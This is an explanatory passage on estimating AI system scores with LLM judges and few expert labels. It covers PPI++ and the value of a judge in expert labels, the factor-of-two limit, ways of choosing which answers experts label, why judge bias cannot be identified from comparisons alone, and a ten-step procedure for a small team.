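In both subjects, shared calibration gave a worse answer than no correction. Separate labels removed the false certainty, but Rogan-Gladen's interval in biology was too wide to be useful. PPI++ did best, although it overstated Gemma's lead in biology and its interval missed the true value. The judge was nearly useless on Gemma's biology answers, with a J of 0.09, so the estimate depended mostly on which questions were in the calibration set.

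Fiedler and Lee and colleagues consider different kinds of distribution shift, so their findings are compatible. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the systems' accuracy changes, but not when the judge's error rates on their answers change. A team can't tell which kind of shift it faces without expert labels on the new system, and once it has those, it can usually get better estimates with PPI++. Shared calibration is therefore most defensible when the system stays the same and only the mix of easy and hard questions changes. Even then, the judge may catch mistakes on hard questions at a different rate than on easy ones.

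### What a judge is worth in expert labels

The value of a judge depends on the correlation r between its labels and the experts' labels on one system's answers. With unlimited machine labels, the team knows the judge's overall average p exactly. The PPI++ estimate is then the average, over the n calibration answers, of

expert label − λ × (machine label − p)

The variance of this quantity for one answer is

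Var(expert) − 2λ·Cov + λ²·Var(machine)

where Cov is the covariance between the two labels. It is smallest when λ = Cov / Var(machine), and then equals Var(expert) × (1 − r²). The judge has explained a share r² of the variation in the expert labels, so the experts only have to account for the rest. The estimate is as precise as one from

n / (1 − r²)

expert labels without a judge. For right-or-wrong labels, r² = t(1 − t)·J² / [p(1 − p)]. For A this is 0.24 × 0.4225 / 0.2139 = 0.474, so 200 labels are worth 200 / 0.526, or about 380.

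| Correlation r | Value of 100 expert labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

A judge has to be very good before it replaces most of the expert work. If it misses enough of A's mistakes to lower its specificity to 0.45, the 200 expert labels are only as informative as about 260 would be without the judge. High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving. If a system is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the experts on 82% of answers and has no average bias, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs (r = 0), so it saves no expert work.

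Machine labels also cost money, so their number, N, is limited. With n expert labels, r² in the formula then becomes r² / (1 + n/N). Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated a judge with a correlation of 0.9, 500 expert labels and 1,000 machine labels. The combined estimate was as precise as one from about 1,100 expert labels alone, as the formula predicts. Unlimited machine labels would have raised that to about 2,600.

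Merad and colleagues also tested the method on 568 conversations that experts had labelled for whether an AI assistant's behaviour was a security risk. The judge labelled about 65% of the conversations as risky, compared with 52% for the experts. At a correlation of 0.59, the formula implies that combining the judge's labels with 100 expert labels gives about the same precision as 140 expert labels alone. The saving is modest, but the correction also removed the judge's 13-point bias. PPI's 95% intervals contained the experts' figure about as often as they should, whereas intervals from the judge's labels alone rarely did.

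Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used PPI to estimate the share of the first four results that were relevant in shopping searches. With 30 queries labelled by people and 60,000 labelled by Claude 3 Sonnet, the standard error fell from 4.45 points to 3.50, about the same as if people had labelled 48 queries and no machine labels were used. The machine labels cost $946, which is a lot for the equivalent of 18 more human-labelled queries. However, 3,000 machine-labelled queries worked almost as well and would have cost about $47 at the same rate.

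In the same study, 100 human labels and two hours of expert time were enough to rank three versions of a working search engine. A live trial with customers then confirmed the order, and the top version raised daily sales by about 4%. The result is encouraging, but a random ordering of three versions would be right one time in six.

When experts are expensive, even a saving of less than half is worthwhile. If an expert takes five minutes per answer, the 180 labels saved for A amount to 15 hours of work, or $7,500 at the $500 an hour that Unell and colleagues cite for an oncologist.

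### The factor-of-two limit

New systems are often as accurate as the best available judge, which limits how much expert work the judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, r² is at most 0.5. Machine labels can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many the team adds.

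To see why, suppose a system gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and also rejects 10 right ones. Only half of its 20 rejections are then justified, and experts still have to find out that share. In this case r² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels are worth 180. As errors become rarer, the best possible value approaches 200 but never passes it.

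The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Experts and judge both give yes-or-no labels, and agree on at least half of the answers.
- The judge's rate of agreement with the experts is no higher than the system's own score.
- The team picks the answers for expert labelling at random.
- The correction is unbiased, and uses only the labels and not the content of the questions.

The second assumption makes sense only if grading an answer is about as hard as producing it. That assumption doesn't hold for A, because the judge agrees with the experts on 85% of A's answers while A is right on only 60%. Even so, each expert label combined with the judge's labels was worth only 1.9 expert labels without the judge. With the same judge, that figure would fall to about 1.6 for a system that is right 90% of the time and 1.4 for one that is right 95% of the time.

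Dorner and colleagues compared this limit with real data. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with answers from a leading model of the time. The best possible value of an expert label stayed below two except when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, even when GPT-4 graded weaker models such as Llama 3 70B. On votes between chatbots, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it.

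Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no slightly raised the value of each expert label. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the value rose just above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also proved that the limit under PPI is higher for better judges. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, an expert label can be worth up to four labels used without the judge.

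Without any expert labels, a judge that is less accurate than the systems it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One system gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a better system gets those 80 right plus 15 more. If the team uses the judge's answers as the key, the first system scores 95 and the better one scores 85, because a system loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

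The experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. The proof doesn't depend on any particular model, but its assumptions may not always hold. The most useful exception is a task where grading is much easier than answering. In the test on solar-cell research, Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.98 when given the answer key and 0.56 when given only the question and the answer. If the correlations were as high as these kappas, each expert label would be worth about 25 with the key and about 1.5 without it. Expert time may be better spent writing an answer key or a rubric than grading more answers.

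Another way round the limit is to accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's score and the judge's error rates together. They choose the values that best fit all the labels, while keeping the error rates within a range that the calibration set makes plausible. This reduced the mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A 9% reduction is like having about 10% more expert labels.

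A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and handled each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to having about 40% more labels. Typical gains were smaller, and the largest came when expert labels were few. The method improves on earlier corrections but still needs experts.

### Choosing what the experts label

A team can also save expert time by choosing which answers to send to the experts. Which answers it should send depends on whether it wants to estimate a system's score, measure the judge's reliability, or find the best system.

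To estimate a system's score, Merad and colleagues describe active sampling, in which the team is more likely to send experts the answers that the judge is unsure about. To keep the estimate unbiased, the team records each answer's probability of being picked and weights its label by 1 divided by that probability, so an answer with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, as with the search judges that were over 95% confident whether right or wrong, the method saves no expert work and can make the estimate less precise. A team that sends only the doubtful answers to experts, without weights, gets biased estimates of how well both the system and the judge perform.

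Metric Match, from Unell and colleagues, estimates how reliable a judge is:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size the experts can afford to label.
3. For each subset, the program calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models, and picks the subset where this agreement is closest to its value over all the items.
4. Experts label that subset, and the team calculates the judge's agreement with them.

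Over 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with picking items at random, and needed 32.5% fewer expert labels for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, it saved about $1,040. The method assumes that a subset typical of agreement among models is also typical of agreement with experts. This could fail where models share a mistake that experts don't make, though a subset picked from 20 random ones is unlikely to be much worse than an ordinary random sample. Because the estimate is biased, a team shouldn't use the same subset to correct a system's score with PPI.

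Finding the best system takes fewer labels than measuring how good it is, because experts can skip questions that the leading candidates all answer alike. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Select-LLM, a method that repeatedly picks the question on which the likeliest winners differ most. An expert writes the right answer, and the program raises the estimated chances that the models with the closest answers are the best. In tests using existing results from 156 models on 23 datasets, Select-LLM needed fewer expert answers than every alternative tried, by up to 82%.

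Select-LLM needs no judge, but a program must be able to compare the answers with a reference, so the method suits short factual questions better than medical advice. The 82% figure is from the most favourable dataset. The questions the method picks are unusually contentious, so the winning model's score on them is a poor guide to how often that model will be right in use.

### What more machine labels cannot reveal

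Some developers try to correct an LLM judge without experts. If the judge may be biased toward elaborate answers, for example, the developers fit a statistical model that estimates both that bias and each answer's quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons between answers can't separate quality from the bias.

In such a model, each answer has a quality θ and a feature x, which is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The judge's taste for elaboration is c. The chance that it prefers answer a to answer b depends only on

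(θa + c·xa) − (θb + c·xb)

If we raise the quality of every elaborate answer by 0.5 and lower c by 0.5, each sum stays the same and so does every predicted verdict. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts alone whether elaborate answers are better or the judge is biased toward them. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where even 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

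Software still produces a "corrected" ranking, because it assumes in advance that quality is unrelated to elaboration. The researchers tested this on sets of 30 answers assembled from true and false statements, with elaboration added independently of quality so that the assumption was correct. For five cheap but competent judges, the correction found one or more extra members of the true top five on average. On two existing benchmarks where longer answers did tend to be better, the correction made the results worse.

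Xu and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to have experts label at least 10 items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. In 6,000 trials, this check never approved a harmful correction, though the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The second, which needs no experts, is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that any preference between them must come from the judge's bias about style. Similarly, showing two answers in both orders reveals a preference for whichever comes first. These tests can detect only biases that someone has thought of, whereas expert labels on a system's own answers measure the combined effect of all biases.

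### A procedure for a small team

The following steps are for a team that wants to compare a few systems and report their scores.

1. Decide how precise the scores must be. Without a judge, a margin of error of m takes about 3.84 × t(1 − t) / m² expert labels per system, where t is a rough guess at its score. For a system that is right about 60% of the time, a margin of 5 points takes about 370 labels.
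2. Draw 50 real questions at random and run every system on them. Have experts label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the systems.
3. Run the judge on the same answers. For each system, calculate sensitivity, specificity, J and r². Arawjo recommends correcting a judge's scores only if r² is at least about 0.4, and not using the judge at all if it is below 0.2. With 50 labels these figures are rough, since a measured r of 0.69 could really be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.
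4. If the judge is too poor, give it a reference answer or a rubric for each question and repeat step 3 on the same labels. Because the team has now adjusted the judge to these answers, it should leave them out of the final calibration set.
5. Multiply the number from step 1 by (1 − r²) to see how many expert labels each system needs. With an r² of 0.47, 370 becomes about 195. Draw the remaining answers at random too.
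6. Run the judge on at least ten times as many other answers from each system. For A, this achieves most of the possible saving, since each expert label is worth about 1.76 instead of 1.90.
7. Correct each system's score with PPI++, using only the expert labels on that system's own answers. Arawjo's free program evalstats and GLIDE, from Merad and colleagues, both do this. Evalstats gives no statistics for fewer than 15 expert labels, and GLIDE's standard intervals need about 50. For smaller sets, GLIDE offers intervals based on resampling.
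8. Calculate an interval for the difference between systems, keeping together the answers to the same question. If the interval includes zero, treat the systems as tied or collect more expert labels.
9. Report the raw and corrected scores, the number of expert labels, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system.
10. When a new version of a system arrives, have experts label a fresh sample of its answers. When only the judge changes, run the new judge on the answers that experts have already labelled, which takes no more expert time.
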